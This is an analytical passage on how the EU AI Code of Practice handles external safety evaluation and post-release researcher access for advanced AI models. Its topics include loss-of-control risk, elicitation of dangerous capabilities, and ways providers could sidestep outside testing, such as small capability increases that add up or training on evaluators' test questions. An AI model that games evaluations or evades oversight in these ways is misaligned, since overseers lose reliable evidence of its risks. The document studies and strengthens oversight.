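Such an evaluator might only be able to tell the provider its conclusion, for instance that the model reveals too much about one stage of a weapon's design. The provider would have to fix the problem without knowing all the details, and would find it hard to dispute the conclusion in writing, which the drafts allowed it to do. The AI Office might receive a report that omits the most important details, especially if the evaluator belonged to a government outside the EU. Government evaluators may also have their own interests. An intelligence service that learns of a model's new hacking skill might prefer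 to use it rather than have it removed.

### Which safeguards existed

The remedies were at very different stages, so an objection that was weak for one kind of access could be strong for another.

| Safeguard | What it mainly protects | How far it had come |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality contracts | Trade secrets | In use for selected assessors, according to Microsoft |
| Fine-tuning and token probabilities through an interface | Weights | OpenAI had offered both in some form by 2023, according to Charnock and colleagues |
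| Government evaluators | Classified and dangerous knowledge | The British and American institutes had tested models before release |
| Screened staff and escorted visits | Trade secrets, dangerous knowledge | Routine in other industries |
| Secure rooms with white-box access | Weights | A proposal, with no public pilot on a closed model by January 2026 |
| Trusted execution environments | Weights and test questions | Unproven on very large models |
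| Homomorphic encryption | Weights and test questions | Far from ready |

Providers therefore had a reasonable objection to compulsory white-box access in early 2025, but a much weaker one to tests that used a helpful-only version of the model, its hidden reasoning or limited fine-tuning. By January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had gone further, giving the two government institutes several versions of their safeguards and details of how the safeguards worked and where they were known to be weak. Charnock and colleagues count this as part of the state of the art in access. It is less clear that the companies would share as much with a small private firm.

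Safeguards also take up staff time, since somebody has to set up the accounts, answer the evaluators' questions and check their reports for secrets. Charnock and colleagues recommend a single contact person at the provider, and standard terms so that the parties don't have to negotiate everything from scratch.

### How many evaluators would the Code need?

Microsoft wrote that expert assessors were few but gave no figure. A rough calculation shows how many the third draft might have required. The drafters expected the rules on systemic risk to apply to 5 to 15 companies, and every signatory had to assess at least four risks. The calculation assumes that each company releases one or two new models a year that need external assessment, and that a separate team spends 40 working days on each risk, half on testing and half on preparation and writing.

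At the low end, five companies with one model each would need 20 assessments a year. At the high end, 15 companies with two models each would need 120. A team that works 220 days a year can complete five or six, so the EU would need between 4 and 22 teams, or roughly 20 to 110 specialists at five per team. Although small for an industry, that number is large for a field in which a few organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, had become well known for this work. Companies also tend to release models around the same time, so evaluators would be overbooked in some months and idle in others.

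The shortage would vary by risk. Thousands of people already work as penetration testers, hired to break into their clients' computer systems, and some could learn to test a model's hacking ability. Universities employ many social scientists who study persuasion. Far fewer people understand both biological weapons and language models, and governments hold much of the knowledge about nuclear weapons. Loss of human oversight is a new subject, so its few specialists mostly work for AI companies or for organisations like METR and Apollo.

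Soder and Oueslati called the cost of outside assessment minimal for companies that spend millions or even billions on training, but gave no figure. If a specialist costs €1,000 a day, a team of five working for 40 days costs €200,000, and assessing four risks costs €800,000. This is 0.8% of a €100 million training budget, which supports their claim, but it would be 16% of a €5 million budget, which is too much to call minimal. The cost also depends on the method, since an uplift study with dozens of paid participants and a laboratory costs far more than a set of automated hacking tasks.

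### Would a requirement create a market?

Soder and Oueslati argued that requiring outside assessment by default would ease the shortage of evaluators. Few organisations would train evaluators while providers could stop hiring them at any time, they said, but a rule would give new organisations the certainty to enter the market. Prices would then fall and capacity would grow, which would help smaller providers most because they can't afford to employ experts in every field. Tlaie and Farrell thought that waiting to make evaluation compulsory was risky, since poor practices would become established and harder to change. They suggested starting with the most advanced models or the riskiest uses.

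The argument is partly right, because a firm is more likely to hire a virologist if it expects to sell her work next year. But demand can't produce an experienced virologist in the three extra months that the third draft's grace period gave. In the short term, a strict requirement might mainly raise the price of the few good evaluators and attract newcomers who know how to write a convincing report but not how to test a model.

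The market might also be smaller than its supporters hoped. Soder and Oueslati cited an estimate that AI assurance would be worth $276 billion a year worldwide by 2030, but tests of the most capable models are a tiny part of that. At €200,000 per assessment, the 120 assessments in the high estimate would bring in €24 million a year. This could support a handful of specialised organisations but would hardly persuade a large accounting firm to build a new department. Soder and Oueslati seem to have recognised that demand alone might not be enough, because they also asked the AI Office and member states for grants, competitions and more government evaluators, citing institutes in France, the United Kingdom and the United States as examples to follow. Public money was probably the more important part of their plan for weapons risks, where few private firms could enter the market at any price.

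### The four-week search

Soder and Oueslati propose exempting a provider only after a failed four-week search. Their plan is simpler than the third draft because the provider wouldn't have to show that its model resembled an earlier one, and the AI Office would only have to check whether the search was genuine.

Its weakness is that a provider could choose when to search. If good evaluators are booked three months ahead, a search started four weeks before launch will fail, while one started six months before will probably succeed. The third draft's provision for an early search and early notice to candidates was better in this respect. A provider might also offer too little money, or set confidentiality terms that nobody could accept, and then report that it had found no one.

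Exemptions would also be most common where outside help is most valuable. Suppose each qualified organisation has a 20% chance of being free in the month of the search. With eight such organisations for cyber offence, the chance that none is free is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. With three for nuclear weapons, it is 0.8³, or about 51%, so the provider would be exempt about half the time for a risk it may not be able to judge itself.

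The AI Office could have closed most of these gaps by requiring providers to start the search several months before launch, offer a normal market price, and search separately for each risk. It would also have made sense to keep the third draft's rule that a provider must consider a missing assessment when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Without that rule, a provider whose search failed would have had no outside check and no requirement to make up for it.

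### Accreditation

It is easier to check whether someone has looked for a "qualified" assessor if there is a list of them. The drafters had said in December that the AI Office's guidance would include a list of recognised assessors. Soder and Oueslati wanted the AI Office to run a full accreditation scheme covering competence, independence and integrity. Tlaie and Farrell preferred to have national authorities, such as specialised AI safety institutes, do the accrediting. A single European scheme would save evaluators from applying in several countries, but national institutes would have had more experience of testing models than the AI Office.

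Microsoft warned that standards for judging evaluators didn't exist yet. It thought that setting criteria too early might exclude good evaluators, and objected in particular to requiring credentials such as a doctorate. This is a fair point, because some of the best hackers have no degree, and strict credential requirements would make the shortage of evaluators worse. But without any criteria, a provider could hire whoever was cheapest or least likely to find a problem.

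Accreditors could start with what is easy to check, such as an organisation's information security and its rules on conflicts of interest. To test competence, they could borrow a method from chemistry, in which an organiser sends laboratories samples whose contents it already knows. An accreditor could train a small model with a hidden dangerous ability, give it to several evaluators and see which of them find it. This would test skill directly, without requiring agreement on which degrees matter, although an evaluator that finds a planted ability may still miss one that arises naturally.

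### Can evaluators be independent if providers pay them?

An accredited evaluator may still hesitate to criticise a customer. Casper and colleagues pointed to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law that tightened the rules for auditors after the Enron scandal. The Act lets companies pay their auditors, but it bars an auditor from selling most kinds of consulting to a company whose accounts it checks and requires the partner in charge to change after five years. By analogy, an AI evaluator could accept a fee for testing a model but not a contract to help make the next one safer.

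This would be harder in AI than in accounting because there are so few customers. If five evaluators share 15 providers equally, each has three customers and would lose a third of its income if one left. The third draft's rule against financial dependence might have disqualified many competent evaluators. It would have protected independence but made the shortage worse.

A non-profit that charges nothing avoids this problem but still depends on providers for access. The third draft of the Code also no longer protected it from retaliation for testing models before release.

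Providers could instead pay into a common fund, which the AI Office would use to hire and assign evaluators. Evaluators would then have no reason to please a particular company, but providers would have to show their secrets to people they hadn't chosen, and the AI Office would have more influence over when models launched. Companies that already feared pre-approval would have been unlikely to accept this in a voluntary code. Public funding for evaluators, which Soder and Oueslati proposed, would have reduced the dependence on fees while still letting providers choose their evaluators.

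## July 2025: the final requirement and its two exceptions

The drafters kept external evaluation as the default in the final Code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out the rule in Appendix 3.5 of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* and allowed two exceptions. A provider needs no external evaluators if its model is similarly safe to an earlier one or safer, or if the provider searched early but couldn't appoint anyone qualified.

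The final Code drops the March draft's three-month grace period and its separate exception for safely derived models. It returns to treating each systemic risk individually, as the December draft did, so a provider may need external evaluators for one risk but not for another.

### What external evaluators have to do

For each systemic risk it has identified, a signatory must both evaluate the model internally and ensure that external evaluators do so too. Every signatory has to cover at least the same four risks as in March: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

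External evaluators must meet the same technical standards as the provider's own teams. Their results must be accurate within the test, reproducible, and a fair guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Evaluators must also work hard enough to bring out what the model can do, which the Code calls elicitation, and at least match the skill of the people in the risk scenario. If the scenario involves a criminal group that fine-tunes a model to attack hospitals, an evaluator who only prompts the model in a chat window doesn't meet the standard.

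As in the March draft, external evaluators must do more than review the provider's paperwork. But Appendix 3.5 sets no minimum number of tests, so a provider might run fifteen evaluations of its model's hacking ability and leave only one to the external evaluators.

The duty continues after a model's first launch. For example, if a provider gives an existing model new tools that materially change what it can do, the provider must complete a new full risk assessment, including external evaluation, before releasing the change. It may reuse earlier results that still apply. A signatory must also update the Model Reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

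The Code does not cover models that a company trains and uses only for its own research. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos, who had given the drafters feedback, called this a crucial gap because such models are a significant source of loss-of-control risk.

### Who qualifies

An external evaluator has to meet three criteria:

- significant expertise in the risk, together with technical skill and experience in evaluating models
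- appropriate information security
- an agreement to protect commercially confidential information, if the evaluator needs access to it

The first criterion is stricter than the December draft's, which required technical skill only "where relevant". A weapons scientist who has never tested a model would not qualify alone, but she could serve on a team with a machine learning engineer.

The Glossary makes independence a separate requirement. An evaluator may not depend financially, operationally or managerially on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates, and must reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control. Contract terms and a conflict-of-interest policy should secure this freedom. The Code still doesn't specify whether an evaluator's fee creates financial dependence.

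In the second and third drafts, assessors could also qualify if the AI Office recognised them. The final text drops this option, so the provider decides who meets the criteria and explains its choice in the Model Report. This makes it easier for new organisations to enter the field, because they don't have to wait for an official list, but neither they nor the provider can be certain beforehand that the AI Office will accept them.

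### Access, information and time

Under Appendix 3.4, external evaluators get much the same kinds of resources as internal teams. These include, "as appropriate", access to the model's activations, gradients, token scores and written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators also get information such as the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model), relevant training data and past test results. They need enough computing power to repeat long tests, and engineers who can fix a bug or a refusal that makes the model look less capable than it is.

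"As appropriate" has a narrower meaning here than in Recital 114, because the Glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk. If evaluators need the model's gradients to measure a risk, the provider can't call that access inappropriate just because it is inconvenient. The provider still makes the first decision about what is necessary, and should consider the security risks of deeper access.

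The drafters kept 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. In that time, the team has to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. An evaluator who might be able to read or change an unreleased model's weights may first have to pass a background check, which could take up part of the 20 days if nobody arranged it in advance.

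Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without express permission. As in the March draft, the ban on retaliation covers only testing after release, under Measure 3.5.

### What the provider reports

In the third draft, which the European Commission published in March, the drafters dropped the performance indicators, sharpened the reporting commitments instead, and told stakeholders not to expect indicators in the final Code. The Model Report is therefore the AI Office's main means of checking whether a provider followed Appendix 3.5. Measures 7.2 to 7.4 require the provider to include:

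- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and whether and how the external evaluators' input informed the decision to go ahead
- all evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- a description of the access and other resources that internal and external teams received
- any available reports by external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows
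- the reasons for choosing an evaluator, or a justification if none was involved

A provider can instead arrange for the evaluators to tell the AI Office directly what resources they had. This is useful because an evaluator who had three days instead of 20 has more reason to report the short deadline than the company that set it.

The last item has a gap because Measure 7.4 calls for a justification "if no independent external evaluator was involved". Suppose an outside firm tested a model's hacking ability, but the provider found nobody to test its knowledge of nuclear weapons. One evaluator was involved, so on a literal reading the provider doesn't have to justify the missing nuclear evaluation. The drafters wrote in the chapter's recitals that signatories should interpret the text in light of its purpose, which suggests that the provider should justify it. Adding "for a systemic risk"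 to the sentence would have removed the ambiguity.

The AI Office normally gets the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days after launch. The interim version must include the reasons for going ahead, but it can leave out the evaluators' reports or the justification for having no evaluator. The AI Office might therefore not learn until three weeks after launch that nobody outside the company had tested the model.

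### The first exception: similarly safe or safer models

The first exception depends on a comparison with an earlier model, the safe reference model. Siméon Campos explained the exception's purpose in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. A company might train a large, a medium and a small model together, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If it can show that the large model is safe, and gives the other two similar safeguards, it should have little left to do for them. Campos also called the clause "pretty broad".

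To serve as the safe reference model for a particular risk, a model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Commission published the chapter, or it has completed the Code's full risk process with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- The provider knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

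The drafters assumed that a provider knows enough about its own models. They assumed the same about another company's model only if the provider has everything needed for a full risk assessment, including the weights.

The provider then compares the new model with the reference model. It must not foresee the new model causing the harm in question in a materially different way. The new model's scores on relevant "light-weight" benchmarks (quick tests that need few resources) must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. There must also be no known difference in design, capabilities, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

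These rules fix two problems in the March draft, which had no margin of error for similarly safe models and disqualified any model with an additional modality. Under the final text, adding speech to a model triggers an external evaluation of nuclear risk only if speech could materially increase that risk.

But the drafters also loosened the exception. A provider may disregard "minor increases in capabilities" if they don't materially increase the risk, though it must allow for measurement errors and missing information with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", which the drafters did not quantify.

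If the reference model later loses its status, for instance because researchers discover how dangerous it is, the provider has six months to find another reference or complete everything it had skipped. The new model can stay on the market during that time, but a serious incident with a similar model can still be a reason to reassess it, and the provider must act if it finds the risk unacceptable.

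If a model qualifies as similarly safe for every identified risk, its provider also does not have to update the Model Report every six months or publish a summary of it, and can give outside researchers less access after release. A provider that overstates its model's similarity therefore gains more than the cost of an external evaluation.

### A worked example

Suppose a provider released model A in May 2025 and wants to release model B a year later. It uses A as the reference for all four risks and runs one benchmark per risk. The scores are invented.

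| Risk | Model A | Model B | Other relevant change | External evaluation of B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 61.0% | 61.4% | None | No |
| Cyber offence | 31% | 46% | None | Yes |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 55% | 54% | B can interpret photos of laboratory equipment | Yes |
| Loss of control | 40% | 43% | None | Only if the increase is material |

For manipulation, B scores 0.4 points higher. If the benchmark has 2,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.61 × 0.39 / 2,000), or about 1.5 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

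The provider still needs a safety margin. For example, it might treat an increase of three points as material and claim the exception only if it is 95% confident that the true increase is smaller. The upper limit on the increase is 0.4 + 1.645 × 1.54, or about 2.9 points, so B just passes. With only 500 questions, the limit would be about 5.5 points and B would fail. The Code doesn't prescribe this method, but the example shows why a small benchmark should not be enough to avoid an external evaluation.

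On cyber, B scores 15 points higher than A, which no reasonable provider could call minor. On weapons, B scores slightly lower than A on the written questions, but it can look at a photo of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong. This is a new way to help somebody make a weapon, so the provider can't rely on the lower score.

Loss of control is the disputed case. If the three points reflect a real improvement in the model's ability to work alone for long periods, the provider has to show that this improvement adds no material risk. One company might conclude that external evaluators should test this, while another with the same result might write two paragraphs in its Model Report and go ahead without them.

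B therefore needs two or three external evaluations. Under the March draft it would have needed four, because one new ability was enough to require external evaluation of every identified risk.

The outcome also depends on which benchmarks are "relevant", which two web editions of the chapter define more broadly than the official PDF. In Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial edition by one of the vice-chairs, and in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the benchmarks have to measure general capabilities as well as those specific to the risk. If B also scored ten points higher than A on a test of general reasoning, it could hardly be exempt for any risk under that wording, including manipulation, while under the PDF the provider could argue that general reasoning isn't relevant to manipulation. Zacherl says the official PDF is authoritative, so its looser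 wording applies.

### Older models as references

Any model on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference, even if it never went through the Code's risk process. The March draft had set the cut-off at 2 May. The later date made Claude Opus 4 eligible, as Anthropic released it on 22 May. The chairs named it as one of the most advanced models on the EU market.

The provider must know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable, but no one has to show that the model was safe. A year of public use without a disaster is some evidence of safety, but weak evidence about rare events. A model with a 10% chance per year of contributing to a major attack would have a 90% chance of getting through its first year without doing so.

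The Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring these older models into compliance. A provider might not assess one of them until then. If it found the model's cyber risk unacceptable, it would have until February 2028 to find a new reference for a later model that relied on it. The later model could have been on sale for two years without an external evaluation of its cyber risk.

This weakness matters more for the smaller, cheaper models that companies release between flagships than for the flagships themselves, because a model from early 2025 soon becomes a poor match for the newest flagships. The smaller models may reach many more users, and the only evidence that they are safe may be a comparison with a model that no outsider had to test.

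### Small increases that add up

A similarly safe model can become the reference for the next one without an external evaluation, once it has completed the Code's process and the AI Office has its report. Small increases in capability can therefore add up across successive models if the provider treats each one as minor.

In the example, Model A had a cyber score of 31%, and Model B's jump to 46% clearly required outside testing. If the provider had instead followed A with a series of models that each scored two points more than the last, the eighth would have reached 47%. It would have been more capable than B, but each comparison would have shown only a minor increase.

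This would be harder than it looks from the arithmetic. The provider assesses every model internally and compares the risk with limits that it set in advance and that don't change with each release. It also has to justify every comparison in a Model Report. An honest provider would notice the trend, and an attentive AI Office could see it by comparing the reports.

But the provider sets the internal limits and runs the tests that show whether a model has reached them, which is why people wanted external evaluation. The drafters could have prevented the problem by requiring the reference model to be one that outsiders had tested for the same risk. A provider could then have made any number of small improvements, but would have had to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders had tested.

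### The second exception: no qualified evaluator

A provider may also go without external evaluators if it fails to appoint any despite searching early and promptly notifying those it has identified. The drafters' example of an early search is a public call open for 20 business days. That is about as long as the four-week search proposed by the think tank interface. In March, the drafters had suggested at least two weeks.

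If a provider starts with a public call and then gives the evaluators the usual 20 days, it needs at least 40 business days, or eight weeks. The right-hand column adds invented but plausible times for the steps in between.

| Step | Shortest case | With time for contracts and reports |
|---|---|---|
| Public call | Days 1–20 | Days 1–20 |
| Choosing an evaluator, signing a contract, setting up access | None | Days 21–30 |
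| Testing | Days 21–40 | Days 31–50 |
| Writing the report and considering it | None | Days 51–55 |
| Earliest release | Day 41 | Day 56 |

Some of these weeks don't have to delay a launch, because the provider can publish the call while the model is still in training. Only the tests need a nearly finished version. Because the call is just an example, a provider that already works with a good evaluator could reappoint that evaluator without publishing a call.

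A provider that starts its search late has an awkward incentive. A successful search leads to 20 more days of testing, but if nobody suitable applies, the provider can release the model as soon as it has finished its own work. A provider in a hurry therefore gains time when the search fails, yet the drafters set no minimum fee or number of candidates. The requirement to search "early" is the main protection against this, since a call that opens a month before launch is not early in any useful sense.

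A provider that can't find an external evaluator has to take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it doesn't automatically have to postpone the release. Suppose it has defined a cyber score of 55% as unacceptable and the new model scores 46%. With an external evaluation, it might add a safety margin of five points, which gives 51%. Without one, it might add ten points, which gives 56%. At 56%, it would have to add safeguards, restrict access or hold the model back, and assess the risk again.

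With a margin of eight points instead, the result would have been 54% and the provider could have gone ahead. The Code leaves the size of the adjustment to the provider, so the missing evaluation may delay a release by months or not at all. But an adjustment of zero would be hard to defend, because it would imply that the external evaluators would have added nothing.

### The four texts compared

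| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Every model with systemic risk, but only "as appropriate" | A risk that the model may increase, or that the provider can't assess properly | Every model with systemic risk, from November 2025, for all identified risks | Every model with systemic risk, for each identified risk |
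| Exceptions | None | No assessor found after a search in good faith | Safely derived model; similarly safe or safer model; no assessor found after best efforts | Similarly safe or safer model for that risk; no evaluator appointed despite an early search |
| Who judges | The provider, following any AI Office guidance | The provider, in writing | The provider, using listed criteria | The provider, using listed criteria |
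| Evaluator criteria | None | Recognition by the AI Office, or expertise, skill, security and sufficient independence | Recognition by the AI Office, or expertise, skill, security and no dependence on the provider; confidentiality if needed | Expertise, skill, security and no dependence on the provider; confidentiality if needed |
| Reporting | Internal or external test results | Whether the conditions held, choice of assessor, findings, any disagreement | Assessors' reports, their influence on the decision, reasons for a failed search | Evaluators' reports, their resources and influence, choice of evaluator, or why there was none |

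In all four texts, the provider first judges whether it needs external evaluators. The AI Office can disagree, but it usually sees the provider's reasoning only when the model is released. In its November 2025 summary, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the first exception as covering a model "already proven comparably safe". That description is too generous, because the provider supplies the proof and nobody has to accept it before the release.

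The final text is worded most like the third draft, but its effect on a model with one new ability is closer to that of the second. The hypothetical model from December had a new hacking ability and ordinary powers of manipulation, and nobody at the company could judge its nuclear risk. Under the final text, as in December, outsiders have to test the model's hacking ability but don't have to test its manipulation.

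The final text differs from the second draft on nuclear risk. The drafters didn't bring back the expertise condition, so a company can claim that its model is similarly safe for that risk, though it would need people who understand nuclear weapons to make that claim honestly.

The Ada Lovelace Institute had criticised the March draft for having weaker safeguards than the first draft, but welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves. The July text made this easier again by letting providers claim the exception for one risk at a time and disregard minor increases in risk. It also made exemption harder in other ways by dropping the grace period and the exception for safely derived models, though most derived models will probably count as similarly safe anyway.

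### How people judged the result

In a statement released with the chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs called it "the best framework of its kind in the world". They also wrote that it had required difficult trade-offs and that they had faced legal constraints, but they didn't name external evaluation as an example. Most of the statement was about what the Commission should do next. They wanted regular reviews of the chapter, for instance every two years, and endorsed the June open letter's call for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit.

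Two of their warnings concern external evaluation. They had written the chapter for 5 to 15 providers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. If the Commission left the threshold alone, demand for evaluators could grow far beyond what the drafters had planned for, and searches for evaluators would fail more often. They also wrote that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI. The Office needs someone doing this to recognise when a provider is comparing a new model with the wrong reference.

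Supporters were pleased that the requirement had survived. Papadatos wrote in AI Frontiers that it addressed longstanding concerns about companies "grading their own homework". He quoted the rule without its two exceptions, so his readers might have thought it applied to every model. He was more critical of other parts of the chapter, especially for letting companies decide which risks are acceptable. He contrasted this with American aviation, where the regulator tolerates less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours.

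METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is based mainly on the chapter, shows how a hypothetical developer could implement the Code's requirements and, secondarily, those of a Californian law. METR might itself work as an external evaluator under the Code.

Industry critics in these weeks objected to the Act's duties in general. Papadatos mentioned a letter in which 46 technology executives asked for a two-year pause on the obligations for general-purpose models. A pause would have postponed external evaluation along with the other obligations, but the request is weak evidence of what the executives thought of Appendix 3.5.

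CSET judged that the chapter as a whole went far beyond what companies were doing. It cited a report in which fewer than half of the companies reviewed had described substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Its main complaint was about how little providers must publish. A provider has to publish a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and not at all for a similarly safe or safer model. People outside the AI Office may therefore be unable to tell whether a company used an external evaluator, claimed an exception, or had good grounds for doing so.

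## Access for outside researchers after release

Because providers have to publish so little, people outside the AI Office who want to know how dangerous a model is may have to test it themselves after its release. The drafters covered this research in a separate provision, which attracted much less attention than testing before release. The final version requires deeper access than the drafters first proposed, but it lets providers choose who gets it.

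### Why researchers wanted protection

Anyone with an account can question ChatGPT or Claude, but a safety test often looks like misuse. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will help with a cyberattack has to ask it to, perhaps thousands of times in different words. Providers' terms of service usually forbid such requests, and an automated system may suspend the account. The researcher may also fear a lawsuit for bypassing a safeguard.

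In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues described this problem and asked AI companies for two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue people who test a company's model in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to suspend their accounts for that work. To prevent favouritism, they suggested letting universities or other independent bodies decide which researchers qualify, and letting researchers appeal suspensions.

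Some companies already ran access programmes for researchers, but the paper called these an inadequate substitute because they reached too narrow a group, had too little funding and depended on the companies' interests.

Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) pointed out that the AI Act requires risk assessment and red teaming but sets no minimum conditions for public-interest research on closed models. Britain and the United States had proposed researcher access only in non-binding policy documents.

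### The first two drafts

Under Sub-Measure 17.2 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories would "enable meaningful independent testing" after release, "as appropriate". This duty was weaker than the one to "ensure" testing before release, because a company can enable testing by not obstructing it, but ensuring it means seeing that somebody does it. The drafters mentioned access, resources and assurances against retaliation only as things the duty "could include". They also asked respondents when research safe harbours and systems for reporting vulnerabilities would be appropriate.

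In December, the drafters wrote that few respondents had objected to this part of the first draft. This is weak evidence of agreement, because providers had little reason to oppose a duty they could meet in almost any way they liked. The drafters took the small number of objections as a reason to spell out what a safe harbour might involve.

Under Measure 16.2 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the provider of a closed model would give external assessors "secure and non-restrictive access" to the models it had deployed, subject to rules of engagement and safeguards against misuse. The provider could not restrict what the assessors published as long as they followed a responsible disclosure process, in which researchers report a flaw to the company first and give it time to respond. A provider could also grant access by releasing its model under an open-source licence.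 If it published only the weights, it would have to facilitate research on the model.

The drafters added six possible performance indicators:

- published rules for access, testing, disclosure and reporting
- a bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting flaws, with payment in money or computing time
- access within 30 days of a formal request, barring exceptional circumstances
- a policy that lets assessors publish their findings after a 60-day notification period
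- all independent test results in the Model Report
- a safe harbour policy that protects assessors from legal or financial consequences if they act in good faith and follow the rules

The drafters described the indicators as preliminary, but a deadline for access would have made a practical difference. If a provider replaces its best model every six months, a researcher who gets access after 30 days has about five months to study the model while it is current. If the provider takes five months to answer, the researcher has one month, and most customers will have moved to the next model by the time the results come out.

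The draft was less clear about who could make a formal request. Measure 16.1, on testing before release, set out criteria for qualified assessors, but Measure 16.2 did not refer to them. A provider might therefore have had to deal with a request from anyone who claimed to be an external assessor.

### Microsoft's objection

Microsoft objected to Measure 16.2 of the draft Code in a two-page paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*. According to the Bundestag Lobbyregister, its German subsidiary sent the paper to the economics ministry in Berlin on 10 February 2025. Microsoft wrote that, under the draft, providers would be expected to give external evaluators sufficient time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access on request, which it considered far beyond the current norm of selective access on strict conditions.

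The objection to engineering support depends on how many people may ask for it. If 200 researchers a year each needed two days of an engineer's time, the total would be 400 working days, or the work of about two full-time engineers. Microsoft could easily afford that. But 5,000 researchers would need about 45 engineers, and the draft set no limit on requests.

The objection to "non-restrictive" access was weaker because Microsoft left out the draft's qualifications. The draft allowed rules of engagement and safeguards against misuse, and required access protocols to protect the model's integrity and confidentiality. The practice Microsoft described used "select" assessors, and the draft differed mainly in not saying who would choose them.

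Microsoft wanted the Code to recognise several approaches after release, such as external research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties. The drafters had already included responsible disclosure and bounties, but as additions to guaranteed access. On their own, these approaches leave gaps. A bounty gives nobody a reason to measure how often a model fails or to confirm that a safeguard works, and it doesn't help a researcher whose account the company has suspended.

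The paper did not mention the promise not to retaliate, which was the cheapest part of the Measure. A company needs lawyers to write it and some staff to handle disputes, but hardly any computing power.

The third draft moved the provision to Measure II.11.2 and kept the promise not to retaliate against researchers who tested a model after release. In April, Microsoft asked in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* for both this Measure and the one on testing before release to become optional. It listed conditions under which the Code should at least encourage outside assessment before release, but none for research after release.

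Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that the drafters had by then removed all performance indicators. This also removed the 30-day and 60-day periods. Because the drafters removed the indicators throughout the Code, the change does not show that they had given in to Microsoft on researcher access.

### What Measure 3.5 requires

In the final Code, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, made researcher access part of post-market monitoring, the continuing duty to watch for risks after a model's release. Measure 3.5 requires a signatory to give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators adequate free access to:

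- the most capable version on the market with regard to the systemic risk in question
- that version's written reasoning, if available
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards against that risk, such as a helpful-only version if one exists, and its written reasoning, as available

The second draft covered access only to deployed models. Under the final text, a selected researcher can find out what a model can do when it does not refuse, and can read reasoning that the provider hides from customers. In 2025, few outsiders other than government institutes and a handful of specialised organisations had such access.

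The provider can offer access through an API (an interface for sending queries from other software), on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights. It need not use the same method for everyone. The number of evaluators, the selection criteria and the security measures may differ for access to the marketed version, the model's reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. For example, a provider could give 200 people access to the marketed version and only five access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

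Measure 3.5 does not mention engineering support or computing budgets and sets no deadline for answering applications. The word "non-restrictive" has also been dropped. Microsoft therefore got much of what it had asked for in February, though access remains compulsory and must be free.

The "adequate number" matters because different teams find different problems. If each team has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 67% with five independent teams (1 − 0.8⁵) and 89% with ten. The gain is smaller if the teams use similar methods, so a provider that wants to find flaws should choose researchers with different backgrounds, though the Measure doesn't require this.

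Signatories may look at the results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and may not train their models on the test inputs or outputs without the evaluators' express permission. Suppose a researcher uses 300 questions to test whether a model gives advice on making toxins. If the provider trains the model to refuse those 300 questions, it will get a perfect score on the next test, even if it still answers reworded versions. The researcher would then need a new test to find out whether the model still gives such advice.

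The rule can also slow down a repair, because examples of a failure are useful for training a model not to repeat it. A provider without permission has to write its own examples of the same problem. This takes more work, but the original test can still be used to check whether the repair succeeded.

### Five conditions for the safe harbour

A signatory may not take legal or technical action against the evaluators in retaliation for testing a model or publishing what they found, as long as they:

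1. do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless they have express permission
2. do not intentionally access, modify or use sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law, and if they do come across such data, collect only what is necessary, do not spread it and delete it as soon as legally possible
3. do not deliberately use their access to do anything that seriously endangers the public
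4. do not threaten the signatory, its users or others with what they have found
5. follow the signatory's public procedure for responsible disclosure

Most of these are reasonable and allow for honest mistakes. A researcher who accidentally sees another customer's conversation does not lose protection if they handle it properly. Announcing a publication date under an agreed disclosure policy does not count as a threat.

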